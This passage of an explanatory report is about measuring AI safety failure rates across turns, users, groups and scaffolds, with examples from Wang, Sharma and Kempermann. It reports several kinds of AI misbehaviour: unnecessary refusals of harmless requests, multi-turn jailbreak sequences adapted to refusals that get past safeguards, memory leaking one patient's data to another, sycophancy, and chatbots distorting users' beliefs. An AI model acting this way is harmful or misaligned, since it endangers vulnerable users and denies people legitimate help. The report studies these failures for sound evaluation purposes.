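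For each goal and each kind of sequence, Wang and colleagues ran 50 conversations and calculated a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval. These are the median limits across goals for two of the six models, with two of the four kinds of sequence:

| Model and subject | Random queries, some with a jailbreak | Queries adapted to refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, chemistry and biology | 0.1% to 10.6% | 0.1% to 10.6% |
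| Claude Sonnet 4, cybercrime | 2.8% to 20.5% | 19.5% to 46.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, chemistry and biology | 55.4% to 82.1% | 21.2% to 48.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, cybercrime | 72.1% to 93.5% | 54.3% to 81.3% |

The lower limits are more useful here because they show that DeepSeek-R1 fails often in such conversations. Fifty trials are plenty to show that, but far too few to show that a model is safe. Even if all 50 conversations were safe, the interval for the failure rate would extend to 7.1%.

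The limits apply only to the distribution the conversations were drawn from. For Claude Sonnet 4 on cybercrime, changing how the queries were drawn moved the lower limit from 2.8% to 19.5%. An attacker with a better strategy could succeed more often than any of these intervals suggests, and ordinary users, who rarely pursue such goals, would see far fewer failures. The intervals also don't account for grader mistakes, later versions of the model or different settings. Because they describe averages, a single conversation could fail every time even when the interval is low. The 95% confidence applies to each interval separately, so up to about 14 of the 272 intervals for each model could be expected to miss the true value.

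Wang and colleagues also compared their lower limits with the failure rate when each query was sent on its own. For Mistral Large on cybercrime, the lower limit was more than five percentage points above the single-query rate in 151 of 160 cases. They conclude that single-turn tests substantially underestimate risk. That is true of session risk, but part of the gap arises simply because a session contains more queries. Five independent queries with a 10% risk each give a session risk of 41%, even if the conversation has no effect on the model.

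Another approach starts from the worst case. If a response is safe with probability at least p in every state a conversation could be in, then k turns are all safe with probability at least pᵏ. This bound holds for any sequence of queries within the states considered, so it doesn't depend on a chosen distribution. But it weakens quickly as conversations get longer. For 50 turns, it is 61% with p = 0.99 and 8% with p = 0.95. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to strengthen the bound by grouping similar parts of conversations and treating movement within groups separately from movement between them.

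### Are simulated users realistic enough?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from scripted or simulated users, who may not behave like real people. The simulated users in SIM-VAIL had instructions to stay in character but also to plan messages likely to cause a safety failure. Those in Salmani and Lewis's study never gave up. Most real users are less determined, so the failure rates in these studies probably overstate how often a typical conversation goes wrong. Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest interpreting their results as a "risk floor", which may be fair for the range of problems they found but not for the failure rate in real use.

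The tests could also miss serious failures. Morrin notes that harmful conversations often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks, far beyond the ten turns of SIM-VAIL or the 20 exchanges of *SAFE-Teen*. Simulated users may also be less varied than real ones. Both studies tested the models directly rather than through consumer products, which may add safety filters or memory of earlier conversations.

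Checks by clinicians answer some of these doubts. In SIM-VAIL, 27 clinicians gave individual exchanges an average realism rating of 4.15 out of 5 and judged only 1% clearly artificial. For *SAFE-Teen*, clinicians rated the chosen simulator "very realistic" in 7 of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the other 5, though no teenagers checked its messages. But a set of realistic conversations can still contain the wrong proportions of each kind. SIM-VAIL, for instance, gives psychosis and OCD equal weight.

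The objection is therefore strongest against using these percentages as forecasts. It is weaker against comparisons between copies of the same conversation, because both copies have the same simulated user and history. Those comparisons still assume that real users' messages would affect the model in a similar way to simulated ones, but they don't require the test to match the real mix of users. Recorded conversations would supply real users in a real mix, but if evaluators regenerate only one response in each, as Williams and colleagues did, they can't observe how the user would have replied to the new response.

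## From conversations to users

Most users have more than one session, so their risk builds up over sessions as it does over the turns of a conversation. The number of people affected at a given failure rate therefore depends on how the failures are spread among users.

### How many users one failure rate can affect

If failures are independent, each user's chance of at least one unsafe response in a week is again 1 − (1 − p)^n, with that user's own n and p. The expected share of affected users is the average of this value over all users. For the invented chatbot, where everyone receives 25 responses, here are two cases with the same average failure rate and the same 2,500 expected failures a week:

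| Users who receive | Every user has a rate of 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% of users have a rate of 10%, the rest zero |
|---|---|---|
| At least one unsafe response | 2,497 | 928 |
| At least two | 3 | 729 |
| At least five | Practically none | 98 |

The second case affects 63% fewer people, but it is much worse if the harm comes from repetition. Failures cluster here only because users differ, as in the beta-binomial model with users in place of prompts.

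Clustering also changes how much an improvement helps. OpenAI estimated that, in real use, its October 2025 update led to 65% fewer responses that fell short of its standards in difficult mental health conversations. If the chatbot's failure rate fell by 65% for every user, the number of affected users would also fall by 65% in the first case, from 2,497 to about 875. In the second case it would fall by only 36%, from 928 to 590, because most of the high-risk users would still receive at least one unsafe response a week.

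People also differ in how much they use a chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a four-week trial with 981 participants, who spent an average of 5.3 minutes a day on ChatGPT. Individual averages ranged from 1 to 28 minutes. Suppose 10% of the invented chatbot's users receive half of all its responses, and every response has the same risk. The number of affected users falls only from 2,497 to 2,491, because the same person still rarely receives two failures. But each of these heavy users has a weekly risk of 1.2%, about nine times that of other users.

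Heavy users may have a higher failure rate as well. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that their conversations contained more signs of emotional engagement. In a randomised trial, the few participants who used ChatGPT for far longer than required were more likely to report lower well-being than at the start. This doesn't show that heavy use caused the decline, since people may turn to a chatbot more when they feel worse. But according to the paper, effects on such a small group may disappear in a platform-wide average.

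Social media companies have had a similar dispute. *How User Experience Metrics complement "Content that Requires Enforcement"*, by psychoftech, reports that when press stories cited a critical user survey, Twitter responded that more than 99% of the content people saw was healthy. Both sides could have been right, because if 1% of posts are unhealthy and spread evenly, someone who sees 100 posts has a 63% chance of seeing at least one unhealthy post.

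### OpenAI's figures for messages and users

OpenAI's October 2025 figures on signs of distress allow a comparison of the two levels in a real product. The comparison also needs the number of messages per user, which is roughly 25 a week based on Chatterji and colleagues' totals.

Take 10,000 users, who send 250,000 messages a week. At 0.01%, 25 of those messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If they were spread evenly, they would come from about 25 users, or 0.25%. OpenAI's figure is 0.07%, or 7 users, which means about 3.6 such messages each. The same calculation for emotional reliance, OpenAI's term for an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot, gives five:

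| Sign of distress | Share of messages | Share of weekly users if spread evenly | Share of weekly users reported | Messages per flagged user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 0.25% | 0.07% | 3.6 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.03% | 0.75% | 0.15% | 5.0 |

Someone who had only the message figures and assumed an even spread would overestimate the number of users by these same factors, 3.6 and 5.

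The factors are rough. Since 0.01% is a rounded number, the true value for psychosis or mania could be from about 1.7 to 5.8 messages per user. The calculation also assumes that OpenAI counts a user as soon as one message shows the signs. It doesn't explain why the messages cluster. For someone who sends 25 messages a week, 3.6 is 14% of their use, but for someone who sends 100 it is less than 4%.

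OpenAI also reports user and message figures for suicide, but they use different definitions, so dividing one by the other would be a mistake. The user figure of 0.15% covers explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The message figure of 0.05% also covers implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts. Dividing them would give 8.3 messages per user, but many of those messages could come from people outside the 0.15%. If 0.45% of users showed signs under the broader definition, the average would be only 2.8.

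The user figures can't be added either, because some users show more than one kind of sign, as OpenAI notes. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs of Mental Health Challenges* adds all three user shares to get nearly three million, but depending on the overlap, the total could be as low as 1.2 million.

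Estimating how many users in distress receive unsafe responses also requires the failure rate on these messages. OpenAI published how much that rate had fallen in real use but not the rate itself. If it were 10%, and failures were independent, a user with 3.6 such messages would have about a 32% chance of receiving at least one unsafe response. Among 560,000 people, roughly 180,000 would receive one each week. The number would be lower if the failures clustered among some of those users.

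### From a week to a year

The yearly share of users who show signs of psychosis or mania depends on both the weekly share and how often the same people show signs again. If the same 0.07% of users show signs every week, the yearly share is also 0.07%. If they are different people every week, the yearly share is 52 times as high, or about 3.6%.

Most of the range between these extremes depends on how many people reappear. Let r be the share of each week's flagged users who had already appeared earlier in the year, and suppose that r stays constant and that the user base doesn't change. The first week contributes 0.07% and each of the other 51 weeks adds (1 − r) × 0.07%, so

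yearly share = 0.07% × [1 + 51(1 − r)].

| Share who had appeared before (r) | Yearly share of users | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| 90% | 0.43% | 3.4 million |
| 75% | 0.96% | 7.7 million |
| 50% | 1.9% | 15 million |
| 0% | 3.6% | 29 million |

OpenAI has not published r for these figures. Neither extreme is plausible, because episodes of psychosis or mania often last longer than a week but usually end. The remaining range is wide, but a developer could narrow it a great deal by publishing how many of one week's users were also counted in earlier weeks.

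Unsafe responses raise the same problem. In a week, the invented chatbot's failures affect 2.7 times as many users when they are spread evenly as when they fall on 0.1% of users. Over a year, evenly spread failures reach about 122,000 users, or 12%. Any single week looks the same whether the same 1,000 users stay at high risk all year or a new random group of 1,000 is at high risk each week, but over the year the failures reach at most 1,000 users in the first case and about 47,000 in the second.

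Counting users over a long period also worsens errors in identifying them. Chatterji and colleagues point out that one person may have several accounts, and that ChatGPT uses browser cookies to count people who aren't logged in. Someone who clears their cookies every month could appear as a dozen users in a year. This would make r look too low and the yearly number of people look too high.

### The same response can be safe for one user and not for another

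So far, a response has counted as safe or unsafe no matter who receives it. For personal advice, this is often too simple. A suggestion to fast for a day may be harmless to a healthy adult but dangerous to someone with an eating disorder.

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, measured how much a grader's safety ratings depend on knowing who the user is. They used language models to turn Reddit posts into 48 general questions about health and money, and collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or finance wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. Another language model, o3, rated the answers from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), both with and without seeing the profiles.

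Without a profile, the average score was about 5, or "safe". With a profile, it fell to about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable users, with all three models and on both subjects. For users with low vulnerability, it stayed the same or rose slightly. A grader without a profile therefore seems to score advice as if it were for an average user, which underestimates the risk most for highly vulnerable users.

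Kempermann and colleagues tested whether users could protect themselves by mentioning their circumstances. They added up to five facts from a user's profile to each question. The score for highly vulnerable users rose only from 3 to almost 4, which left a gap of about one point between grading with and without the profile. It made no significant difference whether the facts were those that professionals considered most relevant or those that users said they would mention, and the two sets were largely the same.

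Kempermann and colleagues did not check the grader against human experts, and they used three profiles per level for each theme rather than a sample of real users, so their results are better evidence for the direction of the error than for its size. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) also finds that current models fail to adapt to individual users, and suggests that models could learn about a user from earlier chats.

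Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, obtained such chats by paying 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories. The histories contained 202,590 conversations, including 15,555 about health. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview graded the health responses on a similar scale, using the last few exchanges as context. Each conversation received the score of its worst response, and a score of 3 or below counted as high-risk.

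Depending on the country, 21% to 26% of health conversations were high-risk, but 52% to 62% of people who had health conversations had at least one that was high-risk. About 1.7% of all donated conversations were high-risk health conversations, yet about 35% of all participants had at least one, over periods of up to three years.

Even so, these conversations were spread very unevenly. Participants donated an average of 162 conversations each, so an even spread would have reached about 94% of them. Instead, the affected participants had about eight such conversations each. This is partly because some people ask about health much more than others. Forty percent of participants never did, and among the rest the median was 5 health conversations but the average was about 21.

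Roy Chowdhury and Garimella then compiled a profile of each user from health-related facts in earlier conversations, such as chronic illnesses, and regraded the responses using it. They could do this for 5,657 conversations by 427 users. The high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, for example from 29% to 44% in India. About one in four low-risk conversations became high-risk, while only 6% to 10% of high-risk ones became low-risk. The high-risk share rose most for fitness and lifestyle advice, by 26 to 30 points.

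The instructions for the second grading produced some of this increase. They allowed the grader to subtract a point for highly vulnerable users and add one for users with strong resources, and the average score fell by only 0.6 to 0.7 points. But 12% to 15% of conversations lost three points or more, which is more than a one-point adjustment alone could produce. The grader's accuracy is less certain. One of the researchers traced all 128 high-risk conversations in a sample to a concrete problem, but no clinician reviewed them, and this check can't reveal risky responses that the grader missed. The participants were crowdworkers willing to sell their chat histories, so the percentages may not hold for other users.

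Differences in vulnerability can change both the number of failures and who suffers them. Suppose 10% of the invented chatbot's users are vulnerable, and 1 in 1,000 responses that would be safe for others is unsafe for them. That adds 2,500 failures a week, doubling the total. A vulnerable user's weekly risk of a failure is then 2.7%, about eleven times that of anyone else. A grader without access to user profiles would still report a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for everybody.

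The person at risk isn't always the user. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data, 11% of women's health conversations in Nigeria and 9% in Pakistan concerned a dependant, such as a child. A count of affected users can therefore miss some of the people harmed.

### Memory between sessions

Many chatbots and agents now store information from one session and use it in later ones. This could help a model protect vulnerable users, but it doesn't do so automatically. In the high-risk conversations that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella examined, users had usually already disclosed the facts that made the advice dangerous. ChatGPT used such facts to personalise its answers but didn't add the warnings or referrals those facts warranted.

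Memory can also cause new failures. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant in a medical practice that stores notes about one patient's diabetes treatment. Months later, another diabetic patient asks about medication, and the assistant includes the first patient's details in its reply. Nobody attacked the system, and each note was harmless when the assistant stored it.

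Simply plotting failures over time would not show whether memory is responsible. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email assistant on a mailbox from Enron, the energy company, in the period before its collapse. Failures accumulated both with and without memory, because the emails themselves became more numerous and more sensitive. The main experiment therefore kept the test questions fixed:

1. Fill the memory with the first 200 interactions of a long record, then the first 400, and so on.
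2. At each stage, put the same 40 questions to the assistant, without storing them.
3. Put the questions to the same model with no memory.
4. Count a failure as caused by memory only if the response with memory is unsafe, the one without it is safe, and the unsafe content can be traced to something stored.

The failure rate rose as the memory filled for most of the eight memory systems. In two artificial settings, a medical practice and a university office, the rate reached 30% to 50% for systems that search widely through old material, but stayed flat, often at 10% to 20%, for a system that uses only recent material. Shuffling the stored interactions did not remove the trend, so the amount of stored content seems to matter more than its order.

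These percentages don't describe ordinary use, because Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose questions that had already caused a failure with at least one memory system. They report the same trend at lower rates for randomly chosen questions. The measure also leaves out cases where memory prevented a failure, so it doesn't capture the net effect of memory. But in a separate comparison on natural streams of messages, assistants with memory produced more failures overall than those without.

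They found a similar trend in agents that can use a person's files and run commands, where a failure meant exposing stored passwords or keys. The failure rate rose with the amount of memory in all seven combinations of model and platform. But they tested each combination on only 20 tasks, so GPT-5.4's rates of 10% on one platform and 30% on another represent two and six failures.

If memory raises the risk of failure, tests on new accounts will underestimate that risk for long-standing users. A user of the invented chatbot has about 130 sessions a year, each with a failure risk of about 0.1%. If that risk stayed constant, 12% of users would have at least one failed session in a year. If it rose steadily from 0.1% to 0.3% over the year as the memory filled, 23% would.

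### Risk that appears only across conversations

A grader that reviews one session at a time misses some failures. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes users who show subtle signs of harmful intent in one conversation and make a related request in another. The request may look ordinary by itself, so an answer that looks safe can be a mistake given what the user wrote earlier. In such cases, counting affected users from session labels would give the wrong number even if each label were correct for its session alone.

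OpenAI addresses this problem with what it calls safety summaries, short notes about earlier warning signs. A specially trained model writes them, and ChatGPT uses them only when relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI reports that in tests spanning several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 52% in cases of possible harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm.

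Memory can therefore reduce risk as well as raise it, depending on what the system stores and how the model uses it. But OpenAI doesn't give the share of safe responses before or after the change. An improvement of 52% could mean a rise from 60% to 91%, or from 20% to 30%. Like OpenAI's earlier tests, these used hard cases that don't reflect ordinary use.

The summaries can be wrong. They scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factual accuracy, and a mistaken summary could affect several later conversations. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, which protects privacy but means ChatGPT may miss warning signs that are months apart.

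### Privacy limits on linking a user's sessions

To measure how failures are distributed among users, evaluators have to know which sessions belong to the same person. Linked sessions reveal far more about someone than a single conversation does, particularly if they include health or distress. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella note that platform operators publish only aggregate analyses, and that profiles built to protect users could also be used to monitor them. They suggest keeping such profiles on the user's device, letting them expire, or giving users control over them.

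Chatterji and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, also set strict privacy limits. No researcher read any messages. Software removed personal details, and language models sorted the messages into categories. An outside partner held the data on users' jobs and education and released results only for groups of at least 100 people. The message samples excluded deleted conversations and users who had opted out of sharing data for training or gave their age as under 18. These exclusions are reasonable, but they could remove many of the most sensitive conversations, so a safety estimate from the remaining data could miss the users who matter most.

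Researchers can collect donated histories without a company's cooperation, but the histories come from small groups of volunteers. In the invented chatbot's second case, 0.1% of users have a high failure rate. A panel of 1,252 people would probably include only one or two of these users, and would include none 29% of the time. Kempermann and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the EU's Digital Services Act could also give approved researchers access to individual-level data if regulators designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine.

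A developer can sometimes detect clustered failures without users' complete histories. One of Chatterji and colleagues' samples contained up to six messages from each of about 130,000 users. Suppose a developer drew six responses for each of that many users of the invented chatbot and had software count the failures per user. It would almost certainly find nobody with two or more failures if they were spread evenly, but about 15 such people if they all fell on 0.1% of users. The developer could publish that count without anyone reading a conversation. However, repeated grader errors on the same user's messages would look like real clustering. To learn whether the same people were still at risk months later, the developer would have to keep their results linked to their accounts for that long.

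## Averages that mislead across groups and levels

Because of privacy limits, evaluators often have failure rates for groups, such as countries or topics, but no data linking failures to individual users. A pattern among groups can be the reverse of the pattern among the people in them, so evaluators can't assume that the two match.

### Robinson's literacy figures

The best-known demonstration comes from the sociologist W. S. Robinson, in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950). Robinson used the US census of 1930 to compare birthplace and literacy among people aged ten and over. About 9.9% of foreign-born people were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of people born in the US. A correlation measures how closely two properties go together, from −1 to 1. Robinson calculated it in three ways:

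| Unit compared | Correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy |
|---|---|
| Individual people | +0.118 |
| States | −0.526 |
| Nine regions | −0.619 |

Someone with only the state figures might have concluded that immigrants were more literate than other Americans, when they were about three times as likely to be illiterate. This mistake is called the ecological fallacy, although Robinson's paper doesn't use that name.

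The sign changes because immigrants tended to live in states where people born in the US were unusually literate. R-bloggers' *Open data and ecological fallacy* gives figures for a few states. In one, 3.1% of residents were foreign-born and 7.7% of all residents were illiterate. In another, 18.8% were foreign-born but only 0.8% of all residents were illiterate. Yet in the second state, 2.9% of immigrants were illiterate, about ten times the rate among other residents.

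Covariance, which is a correlation before it is scaled to lie between −1 and 1, shows how this works in general. For the whole population,

total covariance = average covariance within states + covariance between state averages.

The state-level correlation depends only on the last term. In Robinson's data that term is negative and the total is positive, so the relation within states must be positive and strong enough to outweigh it. Robinson derives a similar formula for correlations and concludes that a group correlation almost certainly differs from the individual one. Even when the signs agree, the sizes can differ widely. The correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 for individuals, 0.773 for states and 0.946 for regions.

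The same thing could happen with the invented chatbot. Suppose that in one country, teenagers receive 10% of responses, and the failure rate is 0.03% for them and 0.02% for adults. In a second country, where people use the chatbot mostly for homework, teenagers receive 30% of responses, and the rates are 0.012% for them and 0.002% for adults. The overall failure rate is 0.021% in the first country and 0.005% in the second. The second country looks about four times as safe even though teenagers receive three times the share of responses there and face a higher risk than adults in both countries.

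### What group data can still establish

Overall rates do limit what the rate within a group can be. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, trace the method for calculating these limits to a 1953 paper by Duncan and Davis. Suppose a group makes up a share x of the population, and the overall rate of some outcome is y. The group's own rate can't be higher than y/x, the rate if every case fell within the group. It also can't be lower than (y − (1 − x))/x, because cases outside the group can make up at most 1 − x of the population. If these formulas give values above 100% or below zero, the limits are 100% and zero.

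For the census data, the limits on illiteracy among immigrants are:

| Population | Foreign-born share | Overall illiteracy | Possible range for immigrants | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US | 13.6% | 4.0% | 0% to 29.6% | 9.9% |
| State with many immigrants | 18.8% | 0.8% | 0% to 4.2% | 2.9% |
| State with few immigrants | 3.1% | 7.7% | 0% to 100% | 6.8% |

The limits are most useful when the outcome is rare and the group is large, which is often the case in safety work. If the chatbot fails on 0.01% of all responses, a group that receives 10% of them can have a failure rate of at most 0.1%, but a group that receives 1 response in 10,000 could have a failure rate of 100%. The lower limit is nearly always zero, so a low overall rate can't show that a particular group has a problem. In the homework country, the limits are 0% to 0.017% for teenagers and 0% to 0.007% for adults,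 so either group could be safer.

A single estimate requires an assumption about how people are distributed among the groups. The simplest method is to draw a line through the group results and extend it to an imaginary group made up entirely of the people in question. Kuriwaki and McCartan show that this works if the average outcome for each kind of person is unrelated to the group's size and make-up. For the chatbot, teenagers in countries with many teenage users would need to have the same failure rate, on average, as teenagers elsewhere, and the same would have to be true of adults. Neither condition holds in the example, and the line through the two countries gives an impossible failure rate of −0.05% for a country of teenagers.

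Kuriwaki and McCartan use the 1968 US presidential election to illustrate the problem. The segregationist candidate George Wallace did worse in South Carolina counties with more Black residents, but in North Carolina he did better in such counties. Extending the North Carolina trend to an all-Black county would suggest that Black voters favoured him. But in a survey, only 0.3% of Black voters in the former Confederate states reported voting for Wallace. White voters in North Carolina supported him more where more Black people lived.

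A weaker assumption is that the condition holds among groups that are alike in other measured ways, such as income or region. Analysts can then control for those characteristics, but this may leave too little variation to work with. For example, the share of a county's population that was enslaved in 1860 would help explain the Wallace vote, but it also predicts the Black share of the population in 1968 so closely that a regression that includes both would be highly unstable.

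Kuriwaki and McCartan also tested old and new methods on election data where the true individual results were known. All the methods tended to exaggerate political differences between racial groups and underestimate how many people split their vote between parties. Specialists have studied these problems for decades with good data, so an estimate of teenagers' risk based only on country averages would deserve little trust.

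### When the safer model has the higher failure rate

Comparisons between two averages can also mislead. In Simpson's paradox, a difference that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. Charpentier (2025), in *When Numbers Mislead Us*, gives the example of Sweden and Costa Rica, which the demographer Joel Cohen compared in a 1986 paper. Sweden had the lower death rate in every age group but the higher death rate overall, at 9.29 per 1,000 people compared with 8.12, because its population was much older.

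Now take two models, A and B, each used for coding and for personal support:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in coding | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| Failure rate in personal support | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Support as a share of traffic | 5% | 30% |
| Overall failure rate | 0.069% | 0.247% |

B is safer at both tasks, but its overall failure rate is 3.6 times as high. The overall rates are weighted averages:

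- Model A: 0.95 × 0.02% + 0.05 × 1.0% = 0.069%
- Model B: 0.70 × 0.01% + 0.30 × 0.8% = 0.247%

Support is so much riskier than coding that B's overall rate exceeds A's when support makes up more than about 7.5% of B's traffic.

None of these figures is wrong, but they answer different questions:

| Question | Figure to use | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many failures will each deployment produce? | Overall rate | Per 25 million responses, about 17,000 for A and 62,000 for B |
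| How risky is a response to someone seeking support? | Rate in support | 1.0% with A, 0.8% with B |
| Would A's product be safer with B in it? | Both models' rates on A's traffic | Yes: 0.0495% instead of 0.069% |
| Would B's product be safer with A in it? | Both models' rates on B's traffic | No: 0.314% instead of 0.247% |

A developer who replaced B with A because of the overall rates would increase failures by 27%. This reversal can't happen if both models have the same traffic mix, because a model that is safer in every group is then safer overall. If each model is better at a different task, the mix determines which has the lower overall failure rate, so it should match the product's traffic.

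Holding the mix constant also assumes that the model doesn't affect it. If more people turn to B for personal support because B is warmer than A, the comparison on equal traffic leaves out that effect, while the overall rate includes it. "Personal support" may also be too broad a category. If most of B's support users have mild problems and most of A's are in crisis, splitting the category by severity could show that A is safer for both groups.

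### Rates by topic in 1.5 million conversations

Differences this large between topics occur in real use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could disempower users by distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their own value judgments, or leading them to hand over decisions that depend on their values. Language models rated each of these three forms as absent, mild, moderate or severe.

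| What was counted | Severity | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Potential to distort reality, all topics | Severe | 0.076% |
| Any of the three forms, relationships and lifestyle | Moderate or severe | About 8% |
| Any of the three forms, healthcare and wellness | Moderate or severe | About 5% |
| Any of the three forms, software development | Moderate or severe | Below 1% |

Each of the three forms was severe in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. Software development made up about 40% of the traffic, which lowers every overall average. Someone who uses Claude mainly to discuss relationships would learn little about their own risk from these averages.

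However, the 8% and 0.076% rates are not comparable, so their ratio does not show that relationship conversations are 100 times as risky as the average one. The 8% includes moderate cases and all three forms, while the 0.076% covers only severe cases of one form. A severe case of reality distortion might be a chatbot confirming a delusion about a government plot, whereas a moderate one might be a failure to challenge a misperception.

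A fairer comparison uses the moderate or severe conversations that Sharma and colleagues sorted into clusters: 7,200 for distorted beliefs, 7,883 for value judgments and 13,172 for decisions. If these are all such cases among the 1.5 million conversations, between 0.9% and 1.9% of conversations had at least one of the three forms, depending on how much the groups overlap. The rate for relationships and lifestyle would then be roughly four to nine times the average.

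The division between moderate and severe is also uncertain. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one severity level of the human label, but moderate and severe are only one level apart, so this check doesn't establish how accurate the 0.076% is. All these figures describe the potential for harm. Signs that users had actually adopted distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations, which Sharma and colleagues consider a likely underestimate because people rarely return to report regret.

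Sharma and colleagues also looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose. A shift towards riskier topics could produce such a rise even if no topic became riskier. They found that high-risk topics did become more common, but the rates within those topics also rose, so the shift in topics can't be the whole explanation. The cause could still be a change in who gave feedback on each topic, or in how much users were willing to disclose.

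### From parts to wholes

Robinson's warning made many researchers suspicious of group data. A Harvard Medical School article about a later reanalysis of the same census figures describes the opposite problem, too much emphasis on data about individuals. For example, a state's literacy depends partly on its schools, but a comparison of individuals can't show this if it ignores where they live. The atomistic fallacy is expecting results for members or parts to hold for the group or the whole. An example from AI safety is concluding that a conversation is harmless because every turn in it looks harmless.

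Reading Sharma and colleagues' rates as rates per user would also be a mistake. They analysed each transcript separately, so they couldn't tell whether a few people had most of the severe conversations. Suppose their rate of 0.076% applied to the invented chatbot, whose users have about 130 sessions a year. If severe conversations were spread at random, 9.4% of users would have at least one in a year. If a few users had all of them, in every one of their sessions, only 0.076% of users would be affected.

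They do apply the rate to a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations, estimating 76,000 severe cases a day. This assumes that the chatbot has the same rate as Claude, although they expect rates to vary substantially between providers.

Many products wrap the model in a scaffold, software that calls the model several times and passes the results between calls. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether safety scores for a model on its own still hold inside a scaffold, using six models, four benchmarks and 60,112 scored answers. One of the three scaffolds, map-reduce, has the model split a question into smaller ones, answer each separately and combine the answers.

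With the map-reduce scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6's share of safe answers fell from 85.2% to 69.7%, and DeepSeek V3.2's fell from 70.2% to 55.1%, but Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 89.6% to 90.4%. Scores without a scaffold therefore didn't predict which models would lose most.

Part of the fall occurs because most of the benchmark questions are multiple-choice, and splitting them usually removed the answer options from the sub-questions. Gringras restored the options for 200 questions and five models, which recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models but none for Llama 4. A lower score in a scaffold can therefore reflect a change in the test as well as in the model's behaviour.

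### One score for several kinds of safety

Averaged over all models and benchmarks, map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 percentage points. This figure combines very different results:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Change with map-reduce (points) |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | −19.3 |
| BBQ | Avoiding social bias | About −8 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones | +8.4 |
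| Sycophancy test | Not adapting opinions to please the user | +0.4 |

The pooled figure gives most weight to TruthfulQA and BBQ because they have about 800 questions each, while the other two have 500. If each benchmark had equal weight, the fall would be about 4.7 points instead of 7.3. The number of questions in a benchmark does not reflect how often the problem it tests for occurs in real use or how much harm that problem does.

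Each row is also an average. The change of 0.4 points in sycophancy combines a fall of 16.8 points for Opus 4.6 with a gain of 18.8 for Llama 4 on the same questions. The gain of 8.4 points on XSTest and OR-Bench is harder to interpret, because three quarters of those questions are harmless requests the model should answer. GPT-5.2's rate of unnecessary refusals fell from 57.1% to 37.1%, which counts as an improvement. But Llama 4's refusal rate on requests it should refuse also fell, from 94.4% to 83.2%. A developer concerned about misuse would want to see that result separately.

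Even a pooled change near zero can hide a serious problem. Another scaffold, in which a second copy of the model criticises the first answer, lowered the overall share of safe answers by only 0.8 points. But accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on BBQ questions where the passage contained the answer, while rising from 96.8% to 98.6% on those where the right answer was that nobody could tell. The critic seems to have made models too reluctant to commit to an answer.

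In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) report a similar pattern on the same benchmark after training three small, older models to show less gender bias. With both types of question combined, accuracy improved on most kinds of bias. On the ambiguous questions alone, bias about physical appearance became significantly worse in all three models.

Gringras also estimated the reliability of a single composite score on a scale from 0, where none of the differences between models' scores would carry over to other test conditions, to 1, where all of them would. The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. Gringras concludes that such a score can't support a decision on whether to release a model. But the interval also includes values that would normally count as very good, so the result doesn't show that composite scores are useless. A study with more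 models and benchmarks could narrow the interval.

### A check for each error

The errors differ in the direction of the inference, so they need different checks:

| Error | Evidence is about | Claim is about | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecological fallacy | Groups | Their members | Calculate the limits on members' rates, and collect individual data in at least one group |
| Atomistic fallacy | Members or parts | Groups or wholes | Measure some wholes directly, and compare the result with what the parts predict |
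| Simpson's paradox | Combined averages | Every group within them | Recalculate both averages with the same mix |
| Misleading composite | One score for several measures | Each measure or model | List the separate results, and see whether the conclusion survives other weights |

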